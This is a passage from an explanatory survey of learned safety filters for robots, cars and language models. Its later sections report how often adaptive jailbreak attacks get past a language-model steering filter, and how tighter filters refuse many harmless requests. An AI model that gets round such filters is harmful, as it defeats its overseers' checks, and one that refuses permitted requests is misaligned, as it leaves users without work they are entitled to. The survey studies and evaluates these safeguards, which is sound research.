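As a result, the learned constraint may be right only where the task tested it. All the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so participants mostly corrected it near the gate's top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but not the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if given a target below the gate, and suggest training with more varied targets. Similarly, the pouring task counted a trial as a success if more than 50 g of water ended up in the sink, even if the arm also spilled some on the floor.

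### Wrong and late corrections

The limit assumes that people's corrections point the right way on average, but the algorithm makes a cut after each correction, so one mistake can permanently remove the right weights. Suppose the bystander who wants 0.6 m says "faster" by mistake when the wall robot tries 0.5 m. The range becomes 0–0.5 m, and further correct answers can only lead the robot to 0.5 m, which is 10 cm too close.

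If each correction has a 95% chance of being right, 15 corrections have a 46% chance of all being right. Taking a majority vote of three corrections before each cut would raise this to 90%, but would require three times as many corrections. If every mistake in the drone game had ruined a trial, participants would have had to be right more than 99% of the time to reach an 89% success rate, so many mistakes probably did little harm. Xie and colleagues report that failures usually followed too many wrong corrections. In one of their examples, a participant wrongly pressed "up" at the start and could not undo the effect.

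They suggest allowing some slack in each cut or filtering out suspicious corrections. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies the cutting idea to pairwise comparisons, some of which may be false, but it learns a reward instead of a safety constraint.

A correction in the right direction can also do harm if it comes too late. Suppose the robot is moving toward the wall at 0.5 m/s, and the bystander decides to say "slower" when it is 0.8 m away but takes half a second to react. By then the robot is 0.55 m from the wall. The algorithm assumes that the robot is still in the bystander's safe region, so it concludes that the required clearance is less than 0.55 m and rules out 0.6 m. Xie and colleagues list delays between the recorded correction and the robot's state as a possible cause of failure in the pouring task. The simulated corrections for the pendulum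 satisfied both assumptions, so that test provides no evidence about human error.

### When the box does not contain the right weights

Suppose the bystander wants 2.5 m of clearance, but the engineer's range ends at 2 m. The bystander keeps saying "slower", and the robot tries 1 m, 1.5 m, 1.75 m and so on, approaching 2 m. Xie and colleagues prove that whenever the acceptable weights all lie outside the box, the remaining region shrinks towards zero volume at the box's edge. The proof requires only that the volume goes to zero, which also follows from Zhou's theorem.

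The theorem describes what happens after infinitely many corrections. In practice, the algorithm stops after a maximum number of corrections and reports a failure if the weights are within a small distance of the edge of the box. In a test on the pendulum, the box ended at 0.8 although the second weight should have been 1, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections with the weights close to the edge. This check can cause a false alarm if the right weights are inside the box but near its edge.

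The theorem also assumes that the right weights exist somewhere outside the box, so a larger box could include them. A larger box won't help if the engineer chose the wrong features. Suppose the bystander cares about the robot's speed near the wall, not its distance. They might say "slower" when it rushes in and "faster" when it creeps, and the range would shrink to some clearance between 0 and 2 m. The algorithm would report success even though no clearance is right. It would also report success after the mistaken "faster" in the earlier example, because 0.5 m is well inside the original range.

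### What keeps the robot safe during learning

If its assumptions hold, the method guarantees that learning either succeeds within a known number of corrections or ends with a report of failure, but not that the robot is safe in the meantime. If the bystander wants 1.5 m, the wall robot will come too close on its first try of 1 m unless the bystander reacts in time. Xie and colleagues rely on the person to press an emergency stop and restart the robot from a safe place. They treat everything the robot did before the stop as safe, so safety during learning depends entirely on the person's attention. In the gripper game, the arm was still hitting the slot after four corrections.

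The robot could instead use the most cautious value still possible, initially 2 m. But each cut passes through the value being tried, so "faster" would rule out nothing at 2 m. It would remove a quarter of the range at 1.5 m and half at 1 m. Trying a more cautious value therefore makes the robot slower to learn that it is too cautious. In the two games, Xie and colleagues instead use initial weights that stop the robot from approaching the gate or slot until it has received some corrections.

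Even the right weights don't make the safe set forward invariant. The controller has no final set X_N to ensure a safe plan still exists at the next step, and the pendulum's constraint covers only the next state. A correction that tightens the constraint can also leave the robot outside its new safe set, as happened when a user raised the wall robot's required clearance.

### Giving instructions in words

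A person can't easily use directional corrections to teach a robot to stay off an expensive rug, especially if the engineer didn't include rugs among the features. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the person give this instruction in words. A vision-language model, which links words to images, finds the object in the robot's camera picture and draws a box around it. The software adds the corresponding area of floor to the forbidden states and updates a reachability-based filter, starting from the previous solution to save time.

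They tested this in two simulated homes and on a small wheeled robot that had to avoid an area marked with caution tape. A planner that knew about the new area but had no filter failed in each case. With the filter, the robot avoided the marked area and the ordinary obstacles. It took 26 seconds to reach its goal, while a robot that drove through the tape took 18.

The filter can protect a new area only after the update, which took 3 seconds in one simulation, during which the robot could travel up to 3 m. When the instruction came too late, the robot entered the forbidden area, and the filter could only steer it out as quickly as possible.

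The wording also matters. When Santos and colleagues told the robot to avoid the "floormat and weights", the forbidden area was 0.83 times its true size. With "exercise station", it was 4.04 times its true size and covered most of the room. The larger area only makes the robot less useful, but the smaller one leaves part of the real area unprotected. The reachability proof applies to the area the model found, not the one the person meant. Santos and colleagues suggest calibrating the model's output statistically to provide some assurance.

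*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) handles a wider range of instructions, such as "move slowly near the sofa". The language model GPT-4o fills in a form with the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep and any speed limits. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. A person could check such a form before it takes effect, which would be much harder with 20 learned weights.

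In simulations with perfect sensors, the robot obeyed the instructions in 107 of 110 runs. It reached its goal in 92% of runs with instructions not to go beneath something, but in only 60% with vague ones such as "be extra careful near stairs". In both systems, instructions can only add restrictions, so a misunderstood sentence may block the robot's path but can't make it ignore a wall. Xie and colleagues' method lacks this protection because a mistaken correction can loosen the constraint.

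Feng and colleagues use a predictive filter that samples possible plans at random and looks only a short way ahead, and they state that it does not formally guarantee continued safety. One version accepts a command only if

V′ − V ≥ −5V,

where V is the best safety margin the robot can maintain over the planning period, and V′ is the margin if it carries out the command. As written, this would allow V′ to fall to −4V, which is unsafe. The factor must be at most 1, for the same reason that the wall robot needs αΔt ≤ 1. Multiplying 5 by the controller's time step of 0.05 seconds gives 0.25, so the published formula may simply have left out the time step. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) brings vision-language models to CBF filters.

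## Can driving data show who is expected to give way?

A wall can't get out of the way, so the wall robot has to prevent a collision alone. On a road, the other driver can brake too, and people count on this when they drive. A filter that ignores it has to assume the worst of everyone nearby. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, instead divide the work of avoiding a collision between the drivers and learn the division from recorded traffic. (Cosner also led the quadruped experiment, with a different team.)

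### One condition, two shares

Suppose a robot car and a human-driven car approach each other on a narrow road, each at 4 m/s. Like the wall robot, both can change speed instantly. The gap h is 4 m and α = 1 per second. The gap shrinks at the sum of the two speeds, so the barrier condition is

v_robot + v_human ≤ αh = 4 m/s.

The cars are closing at 8 m/s, so together they must slow by 4 m/s.

A worst-case filter chooses a command that keeps the condition true whatever the human does. If the human can drive at up to 4 m/s, the robot must stop immediately, and it must reverse once the gap is less than 4 m. If the human can drive at up to 8 m/s, the robot must immediately reverse at 4 m/s.

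A responsibility-aware CBF gives each driver a share of the condition instead. Write ḣ = p + q₁u₁ + q₂u₂, where p is the rate of change of h with zero commands and qᵢuᵢ is the effect of driver i's command. Driver i has to satisfy

qᵢuᵢ + ½(p + αh) − γᵢ ≥ 0.

With γᵢ = 0 the driver does half the work. A positive γᵢ means more than half, and a negative one less. The shares must satisfy γ₁ + γ₂ ≥ 0 in every state. Adding the two drivers' conditions gives

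q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ + p + αh ≥ γ₁ + γ₂ ≥ 0,

which is the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −αh for the pair. If both drivers always meet their shares, the safe set is forward invariant, however the shares vary from one scene to the next.

In the example, each car's condition is v ≤ 2 − γ, and an equal split requires each car to slow by 2 m/s. Suppose the learned split is γ = −1 for the robot and γ = 1 for the human, so the robot has to slow by 1 m/s and the human by 3 m/s. If the human slows by only 2 m/s, the cars still close at 5 m/s, which is 1 m/s too fast, even though the robot did everything its filter required.

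An equal split has the same weakness, because a human who slows by only 1 m/s also leaves the pair 1 m/s short. If the shortfall never exceeds s, the guarantee weakens to h ≥ −s/α, as it does with measurement errors. With s = 1 m/s and α = 1, the bound is −1 m, so the cars could collide. Bounding s is also much harder than bounding a sensor's error, because s depends on how a stranger drives.

Each driver must also be able to meet the assigned share of responsibility. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) simulated fleets of robots and found that with an equal split, at least one robot had no admissible command in about half of all control steps. A split computed to help the robot with the least room to manoeuvre cut this to about 6%. In fleets with unequal acceleration limits, it also reduced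 the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160.

*Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences* (Lyu, Luo and Dolan, 2022) assigns each agent a share of the responsibility for avoiding collisions, according to how selfish or cooperative the agent is meant to be. A central computer can send robots their shares, but nobody can assign shares or preferences to human drivers on a public road. Cosner and colleagues therefore try to infer the shares that drivers already expect of one another.

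### Learning shares from Boston traffic

The engineer fixes h in advance, unlike in the methods that learn a barrier from demonstrations. Here h is the smallest distance between two cars over the next second if neither brakes, accelerates or steers, minus 0.4 m. A neural network takes an overhead picture and the motion of both cars, and outputs γ. Cosner and colleagues trained it on nuScenes recordings from Boston's Seaport district. They left out pedestrians and most oncoming traffic, so the network did not learn about head-on meetings like the one in the example.

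A recorded command is consistent with many shares. A driver who slows by 3 m/s satisfies any share up to 3 m/s, and may have slowed to avoid the other car or to park. Cosner and colleagues therefore look for the largest shares that the recorded commands still satisfy. A larger share allows fewer commands, so the recorded one is more probable among those allowed.

Training penalises recorded commands that break the shares, and it also penalises pairs of shares that add up to less than zero, but it doesn't forbid either. If the network outputs shares of −1 and 0 in some scene, the safety theorem doesn't apply there even if both drivers comply with their shares. An engineer could fix a negative sum by adding half of the deficit to each share.

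Cosner and colleagues tested the filter in 120 simulated traffic scenes of 10 seconds each. The nominal controller imitated human driving, but they added 1 m/s² of acceleration to make it drive irresponsibly.

| | Worst case | Equal split | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered (their measure) | 290 | 309 | 308 |
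| Recorded human driving that breaks the condition | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |

The learned split matched the worst-case filter on safety and covered almost as much distance as the equal split. But if the percentages are shares of scenes, the difference in safety is one scene versus three, which could easily be chance.

More surprisingly, the last row shows that human drivers in the validation data broke the learned condition slightly more often than the equal one, so on this measure the network did not describe them better. This may be because training rewards large shares. On a two-lane road, the network gave a car more than half the work whether the other car was ahead or behind. If it treats both cars in a pair this way, their shares add up to more than the proof needs. The filter's safety may then come from extra caution rather than from a better division. Comparing the learned split with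 an equal split with the same extra caution would have separated the two explanations.

The network learned some sensible differences in responsibility. It assigned a car more responsibility for avoiding a car in front of it than one behind it, and it made a car waiting at an intersection responsible for staying out of the way of one already crossing.

The theorem doesn't fully cover these simulations, because the filter could relax the condition when it found no admissible command. This choice of h can make relaxing it necessary. For example, a car on the edge of the safe set that is approaching a stationary car at 12 m/s has to brake at 12 m/s² to stay inside the set, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

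### Learning how far drivers will deviate

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as a driver's willingness to deviate from what they wanted to do. Their model computes both drivers' commands in one optimisation. Leaving out two small correction terms, it minimises

w₁‖u₁ − u₁*‖² + w₂‖u₂ − u₂*‖², subject to ḣ ≥ −αh,

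where u₁* and u₂* are the commands the drivers would have chosen if they had been alone. The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A larger weight makes deviating more costly, so that driver does less. (The paper calls the weights γ, so its γ has the opposite meaning to Cosner and colleagues'.) If both cars in the example want to keep driving at 4 m/s, weights of 0.75 for the robot and 0.25 for the human again make the robot slow by 1 m/s and the human by 3 m/s.

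To learn the weights, the algorithm solves this problem for each recorded moment and compares the result with what the drivers did. It then calculates how the solution would change with the weights and adjusts them to reduce the error. The algorithm recovered the known weights from artificial data. It can also use a network that sets the weights according to the situation, built so that swapping the two cars swaps their weights.

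The human data came from a driving simulator in which pairs of drivers had to swap lanes within a short distance. When one car started behind but was faster, the model learned that the slower car gives way. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, pairs resolved the conflict in different ways, and the model assigned both cars equal responsibility in every position.

Such an average can describe behavior that no driver shows. Suppose that in half of the recordings the first car slows by 4 m/s and the second doesn't slow, and in the other half they switch roles. The best single prediction is that each slows by 2 m/s. A robot that relies on this prediction will slow by 2 m/s too little whenever it meets a driver who doesn't slow down.

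The results also depend on u*, what each driver wanted to do, which nobody recorded, so Remy and colleagues set it with a hand-written rule. If a driver in the example had wanted to slow to 3 m/s anyway, the first 1 m/s of slowing would not count as giving way. The full optimisation also penalises violations of the barrier condition instead of forbidding them. Remy and colleagues accept losing the safety guarantee because they use the model to analyse behaviour rather than to control a car.

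### Predicting several possible divisions

*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) addresses the averaging problem by learning a probability distribution over the weights. In an artificial test, two agents had weights near 0.8 and 0.2 half the time and the reverse otherwise. The model recovered both possibilities.

They then trained the model on five minutes of drone recordings of a busy intersection, from the INTERACTION data set, which gave about 30,000 data points. In one scene, a car had already arrived at the intersection when a second car approached. At first the model predicted that the second car might either speed up or slow down. As that car got closer, the predictions shifted increasingly toward it giving way.

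No recording contains the true weights, so the researchers judged the model by how well it predicted the cars' paths over the next second. The table gives the average error and the share of predictions that were wrong by more than 1 m at some point. The three lower rows show versions of the model that put different limits on the weights.

| Method | Average error | Wrong by more than 1 m |
|---|---|---|
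| Every driver does what they want | 0.406 m | 49.3% |
| Network that predicts commands directly | 0.140 m | 1.3% |
| Weights positive, adding up to 1 | 0.178 m | 10.1% |
| Weights between −1 and 1 | 0.209 m | 8.8% |
| No limits on the weights | 0.221 m | 9.3% |

The version with weights that add up to 1 had the smallest average error of the three, but it gave every car the same weight in every scene. Equal weights could still give a small error because most cars in the recordings were driving at a nearly constant speed. A small prediction error therefore doesn't show that a model has learned who gives way. Predicting commands directly was even more accurate, so the weights offer a way to explain behaviour but make predictions somewhat less accurate.

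### A guarantee that depends on other people

With a distribution, a robot could choose its share so that the other driver will probably do the rest. Suppose recordings of encounters like the one in the example show that the human slows by at least 1.5 m/s in 95% of them. If the robot slows by 2.5 m/s, the two together meet the joint condition 95% of the time. Over 20 independent encounters, the chance that they miss it at least once is 64%. A miss need not cause a crash, because the robot may still have time to brake harder, but the proof no longer rules out a crash.

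Even the 95% holds only if people treat the robot as they treated the drivers in the recordings. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of a Waymo self-driving car with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of other people. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo and 9.57 m in front of a human driver, and the difference was similar when speeds were similar. However, 9.1% of gaps in front of the Waymo were below 5 m, compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers. It isn't possible to tell from the recordings whether drivers were exploiting the Waymo's caution. The Waymo also keeps a larger distance from traffic ahead, which may have changed the gaps available.

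Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people drive differently around automated cars. *In the driver's mind* (2024) found no change in overtaking when the oncoming car was automated. It notes that drivers accepted shorter gaps in two earlier studies that told them how the automated car would behave, while studies that didn't tell them found no significant difference. People may therefore change their driving as they learn what such cars do. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers in a simulator responded differently to automated cars depending on whether the cars yielded, didn't yield or reacted to them.

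A robot that acts on learned shares may change the behaviour it learned from. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this by changing the robot's plan in small steps. After each step, they measure how far people stray from their predicted paths, then add an allowance for how much the next change could affect them. Suppose pedestrians stay within 1 m of the prediction with the required probability, and their paths shift by at most 0.5 m for each 1 m/s² of change in the car's commands. If the next plan changes the commands by 0.4 m/s², the car must allow for deviations of up to 1.2 m.

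This restores a probabilistic guarantee for every step if the first plan is safe and the limit on people's reactions is correct. That limit comes from Lipschitz constants for human behaviour, which are even harder to know than a robot's. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalibrates repeatedly as other agents respond, and gives conditions under which the process settles. Neither method addresses changes that the robot doesn't cause, such as the shifts in traffic density and social norms that *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists.

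A robot can also judge each driver as it meets them. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022) estimates how cooperative another agent is from its behaviour and adjusts the approach rate accordingly. The robot would lower its trust in a driver who slows by 2 m/s when it expected 3 m/s. This relies less on old recordings, but the robot needs enough time and distance to respond.

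### When custom is dangerous

Cosner and colleagues argue that robots need to learn custom because people use their expectations of one another to avoid collisions without explicit coordination. In their method, custom affects only how the work of avoiding a collision is divided, and the engineer still chooses h and α. But custom can divide this work badly. In the lane-swapping data, the faster car had less responsibility, so a robot using those weights could reduce its own share by speeding up.

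A common driving habit can also be illegal, and a regulator can reject it even without evidence of harm. In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through stop signs, as many drivers do. The resulting recall covered up to 53,822 vehicles, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2022). Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) says that the company decided to disable the feature after two meetings with the regulator, although it knew of no crashes or injuries.

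Learned shares of responsibility can also influence who is blamed for a crash. Cosner and colleagues used theirs to analyse a collision in which one car turned onto a road in front of another. At first the network gave the turning car more responsibility, but the shares became similar as it entered the lane. The other driver kept accelerating, and the researchers concluded that this driver was "ultimately culpable", although they call the analysis subjective. A rule that gives priority to traffic already on the road could reverse that verdict. The researchers plan to add explicit traffic rules to the method.

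## What is left of the guarantee when the filter is a neural network?

A neural network can serve as the function h when nobody can write the danger down as a formula, for example when a robot arm must not spill sweets from an open bag. The safety proof stays the same. It requires that no state with h ≥ 0 is a failure, and that each of these states has an allowed command that satisfies the barrier condition. Training only pushes the network towards meeting both requirements at the states in its data. Tabbara and Sibai (2025) point out in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* that learned filters therefore lack the guarantees of formally verified ones.

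Engineers have four main ways to recover some guarantee after training.

| Method | What it proves | What makes it expensive | New nominal controller | New α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound and dense samples | Barrier condition at every state in a region | Number of state variables | Still valid | Still valid if α is larger |
| Exhaustive search by a solver | The same | Size of the network, number of state variables | Still valid | Still valid if α is larger |
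| Safety built into the formula | Only what the formula ensures | Nothing to check | Still valid | Still valid |
| Held-out test runs | A limit on the failure rate in similar runs | How rare failures must be | Repeat the runs | Repeat the runs |

### Checking every state

Robey and colleagues' theorem for demonstrations uses the first method, and its main drawback is the number of samples it needs. With a neural network, finding the Lipschitz constant is also a problem. A simple upper bound is the product of the most that each layer can stretch distances. If three layers can each double a distance, the bound is 8, even if the network's output never changes by more than 1 per unit of input. The samples then have to be eight times as close together as necessary, which in six dimensions means 262,144 times as many. Tabbara and Sibai's training penalises changes in h between successive recorded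 states. This tends to make the network smoother, but gives no upper bound on its slope elsewhere.

A solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a state with h ≥ 0 where every allowed command violates the barrier condition. It divides the states into pieces, bounds the network's output on each piece, and splits any piece where the bound is too loose. If it covers all the pieces without finding a counterexample, it has proved the condition.

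Suppose the network for the wall robot that can change speed instantly is

h(c) = 1 − max(0, c − 1.5) − max(0, 1.5 − c),

where c is the clearance. Below 1.5 m this is c − 0.5, and above 1.5 m it is 2.5 − c. Standing still satisfies the barrier condition wherever h ≥ 0, so two short calculations cover every clearance. But each max unit can be on or off, and a network with 128 units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Solvers can rule out many at once, but the work can still grow exponentially. A counterexample is useful too, because engineers can add it to the training data.

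People can change the nominal controller freely because neither check involves it. One check can also cover a range of filter settings. Where h ≥ 0, the filter's condition in the combined theorem gets easier to meet as α rises and harder as φ, a or b rises. So if some command meets the condition at every such state for the smallest α and the largest φ, a and b, some command also meets it for every other combination in the range. Just outside the safe set, where h is negative, the check has to use the largest α instead. An engineer could verify the network once and then let a preference search use any setting in that range. The margins must still be large enough for the sensor error, but checking this takes only arithmetic once the Lipschitz constants are known.

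Moving the edge of the safe set requires a new check. If a user moves it from h = 0 to h = 0.2, the old check guarantees only that some command gives ḣ ≥ −0.2α on the new edge, but staying inside the new set requires a command that gives ḣ ≥ 0 there.

### Building safety into the formula

Manda and colleagues write the barrier as

h(x) = c(x) − δ(x),

where c is the engineer's smooth function for the constraints and δ is a neural network that can output only positive numbers. Whatever the network's weights are, h is below c, so the filter's safe set lies inside the engineer's. This settles the first of the two facts without any checking, even if someone retrains the network on a user's data.

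The second fact, that an allowed command always exists, remains unproven. Suppose the wall robot can brake at 3 m/s² and has clearance c, so the correct δ is its stopping distance, v²/6. If the network learns v²/12 instead, a robot moving at 3 m/s with 1 m of clearance has h = c − δ = 0.25, which counts as safe, although it needs 1.5 m to stop. Manda and colleagues train δ with an equation from reachability theory whose exact solution gives the largest set of states in which the machine can stay. Training reduces the average error in this equation at sampled states, so it doesn't prove that an allowed command exists at every one of them.

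He, Shi and colleagues (2025) explicitly account for the learning error in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*. Their function evaluates a state and a command together, so the filter needs no equations of motion while it runs. If they learn the function from a controller already known to be safe, and the learning error has a known upper bound, they can keep the guarantee by tightening the original constraints and slightly relaxing the learned condition, so that an admissible command always remains. If they use reinforcement learning instead, which improves a controller by trial and error, the learning error may have no bound and the guarantee is lost.

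The error bound must hold for every relevant pair of state and command. If it comes from dense samples, each command variable adds a dimension to the space to sample.

### Counting failures in test runs

If a filter causes no failures in n independent test runs, its true failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. This bound is 5% after 59 runs, 1% after 299 and 0.1% after 2,995. It doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so the method works even for filters that use camera images. But it only bounds the failure rate under the tested conditions, which is a weaker guarantee than forward invariance.

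Changing α or the nominal controller changes the runs, so the old count no longer applies. If people can choose freely among 100 settings, the team has to test all of them. To be 95% confident that every setting has a failure rate below 1%, the team needs 757 runs without failure for each one.

The filter also changes which states the machine visits. Tabbara and Sibai describe the usual remedy, which is to run the filter, label the new states, retrain the filter and repeat until the results settle. Statistical bounds can then apply, but the machine has to run with unfinished filters first. Their own method uses only existing recordings of safe and unsafe runs. It lowers h at the states that random commands would lead to, without raising it at the recorded next states, which encourages the filter to keep the machine where there is data. They report better safety than earlier methods in four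 simulated tasks, with little loss of performance, but they give no proof.

### Filters that work from camera images

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) builds a filter for the bag of sweets without equations of motion. A world model, a network trained on recordings, turns each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how a command will change it. A state is safe if a person looking at the image would not label it a failure, such as spilled sweets. A second network uses these yes-or-no labels to learn a margin ℓ, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

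The filter also has to anticipate failures, so it uses the same value as other reachability-based filters, the smallest margin under the best possible control:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)},

where the maximum is over the states s′ that the robot can reach with one command. The filter accepts a command if V(s′) ≥ γV(s), with γ between 0 and 1. This is the barrier condition for discrete steps, with γ in place of 1 − αΔt, so a larger γ is more cautious. By the formula for V, the best next state is always at least as good as the current one. If V were exact, users could therefore choose any γ and the filter would always have an admissible command.

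The learned V is not exact, partly because training uses a discount factor λ below 1:

V(s) = (1 − λ)ℓ(s) + λ min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}.

With λ = 0.95, a state with ℓ = 1 whose best next state has V = −0.05 gets a value of 0.0025, so it counts as safe even though every command leads to a state that counts as unsafe. The filter requires a small extra margin to allow for learning errors, but no theorem shows how large the margin has to be.

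Nakamura and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of V is bounded by a multiple of that of ℓ, if the discount is strong enough for the dynamics. A margin ℓ learned as a plain classifier is nearly constant and then jumps at the edge of failure, which gives the filter little warning. They therefore penalise steep slopes in ℓ during training, and train V on the commands that the nominal controller tends to choose.

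The filters were tested on a real robot arm whose nominal controller had learned both safe and unsafe ways to lift the bag. Each version had 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to a safe controller near danger | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier condition, plain classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
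| Barrier condition, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, but only the smooth version let the robot finish the job more often. Sixty trials without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to 4.9% from similar starting conditions. Nakamura and colleagues state that their reliance on learned components rules out formal safety guarantees. Changing γ needs no retraining, but the test results apply only to the values they tried. Someone who considers a tilted bag a failure would need new labels and a new V.

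### Filters on generated text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to these probabilities. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the command. Its filter removes tokens that fail a barrier condition, then rescales the remaining probabilities.

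Text has no measured distance from danger, so a second model has to supply h. The experiments in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) use a sentiment classifier that gives text a positive, a neutral and a negative score. h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two, so "safe" means that the classifier rates the text as positive. The filter keeps a token if h after adding it is at least γ times h before. If h is 0.5 and γ is 0.8, the next token must leave h at 0.4 or more.

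The theorem proves that the filter makes the smallest possible change to the model's token probabilities, by a standard measure of difference. If the text starts with h ≥ 0, h also stays nonnegative, because every accepted token preserves this condition. However, there is no proof that an acceptable token will always exist. The classifier also has to judge unfinished sentences, so the filter may block "You are clumsy" before the model can add a compliment.

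The tests used Llama 3 8B and 50 openings that had led it to write text the classifier did not rate as positive. A different language model rated how positive the texts were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.24 without the filter, 0.35 to 0.39 with γ between 0 and 0.8, and 0.66 with γ = 1. The filter controls only the classifier's score, and the second model rated many of the texts much less positive than the classifier did. With γ = 1, the filter does not allow h to fall, and it rejected about 10,500 tokens for each text of up to 30 new tokens. One of these texts ended in a string of hashtags.

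### Proofs about an idealised language model

In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) treat the model's layers as continuous time and add one token at the start of the prompt, which a controller can steer without limit. They call the model safe if a smooth toxicity score stays below a threshold. The added token affects the score only indirectly, much as a car's brakes change its speed before they change its distance from an obstacle. They prove that the threshold minus the score is a valid CBF of a more general kind for almost every choice of the model's attention weights, as long as the score's slope is not zero near or beyond the threshold. They ran no experiments and left the controller's design to others.

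*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) requires the score to stay a set margin below the threshold. If the filter uses a smooth copy of the real classifier that is wrong by at most η, a margin larger than η also keeps the real score below the threshold.

Singh and colleagues also explain that "almost every" is weaker than it sounds because the exceptional weights can differ from one state to the next. Engineers therefore still have to check a particular trained model throughout the region where it operates. That would be demanding, since language models usually describe each token with thousands of numbers. In 150 simulated runs of a model with just two tokens, the score never crossed the threshold, but 1.3% of the runs breached the margin, probably because the proof assumes continuous control while the simulation updated the command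 in steps. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover deployed language models.

### Steering a real model's internal state

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a learned barrier to real language models. It trains h on the lists of numbers that one layer of the model produces for each token in safe and unsafe answers. Each token gets the label of the whole answer. If h is negative while the model is writing, the filter shifts the current token's list towards the learned safe set.

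Tran and colleagues prove that each shift satisfies the barrier condition under a simple local model, where the filter directly controls the change in the list. The theorem does not show that the learned set matches harmful text, and they say they offer no strict worst-case guarantee for what the model writes.

In the tests, a larger α makes the filter more cautious. This is because the filter acts only when h is already negative, and the barrier condition then requires h to return toward zero faster when α is larger. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, against attacks designed to adapt to the defence.

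| α | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

Tran and colleagues recommend adjusting α to suit the application and use 0.01 in their main tests. In those tests, the filter reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks on four models from between 6% and 51% to at most 1.3%. But adaptive attacks still succeeded 53% of the time on one of the models, Gemma-2-9B. The largest of the four has 9 billion parameters, so the tests don't show how the method would work on today's leading models. A later method, *RBCBF*, goes back to an earlier point in the text and corrects it from there.

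### Guardrails that depend on the user

*PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues that one safety standard can't suit everyone. For example, advice to take an ordinary painkiller may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone on blood thinners. The paper's system is a guardrail, a set of checks around an AI agent (a language model that plans and uses tools). One component infers the user's health, finances, personality and mood from earlier conversations. Another uses this profile to score each request's risk from 0 to 100, then allows the request, allows it with restrictions, refuses it but offers an alternative, or refuses it outright. Further checks cover the agent's plan, tools, memory and final answer.

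"Safe" here means that a language model rates the risk as acceptable for this particular user. The only evidence for the system's safety is test results. Wu and colleagues wrote 132 test cases by hand and used GPT-4o to expand them to about 2,900. Four experts reviewed 200 of these and judged the decision marked as correct to be well chosen in 172. Wu and colleagues report that the system clearly outperformed existing guardrails on this benchmark. But GPT-4o also filtered the cases and wrote the chat histories, so real conversations may reveal a user's situation less clearly.

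Adjusting the risk limit to the user redefines what counts as safe, just as changing the wall robot's required clearance does. If the system misses the blood thinners, it may allow the painkiller. If it wrongly concludes that a user is an experienced investor, it may allow a trade it should have stopped. A designer could prevent the second kind of error by letting profiles add restrictions to a common standard but not remove them, but the agent would then refuse some requests that are safe for the person making them.

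## Does a preferred setting show how much risk a person accepts?

The same preference between filter settings can fit very different levels of risk tolerance, meaning the chance and severity of harm a person accepts in return for better performance. Suppose someone watches the wall robot approach with α = 0.5 and α = 2, and prefers the bolder setting, which saves 3.7 seconds. If that setting also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the choice implies that this person would wait at most 3,700 seconds, or about an hour, to prevent one collision. If the added chance is one in a million, the limit is 43 days. A designer may read the choice as a measure of risk tolerance, but the person probably doesn't know the added chance of a collision.

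The inference from a preferred setting to a risk tolerance needs four premises:

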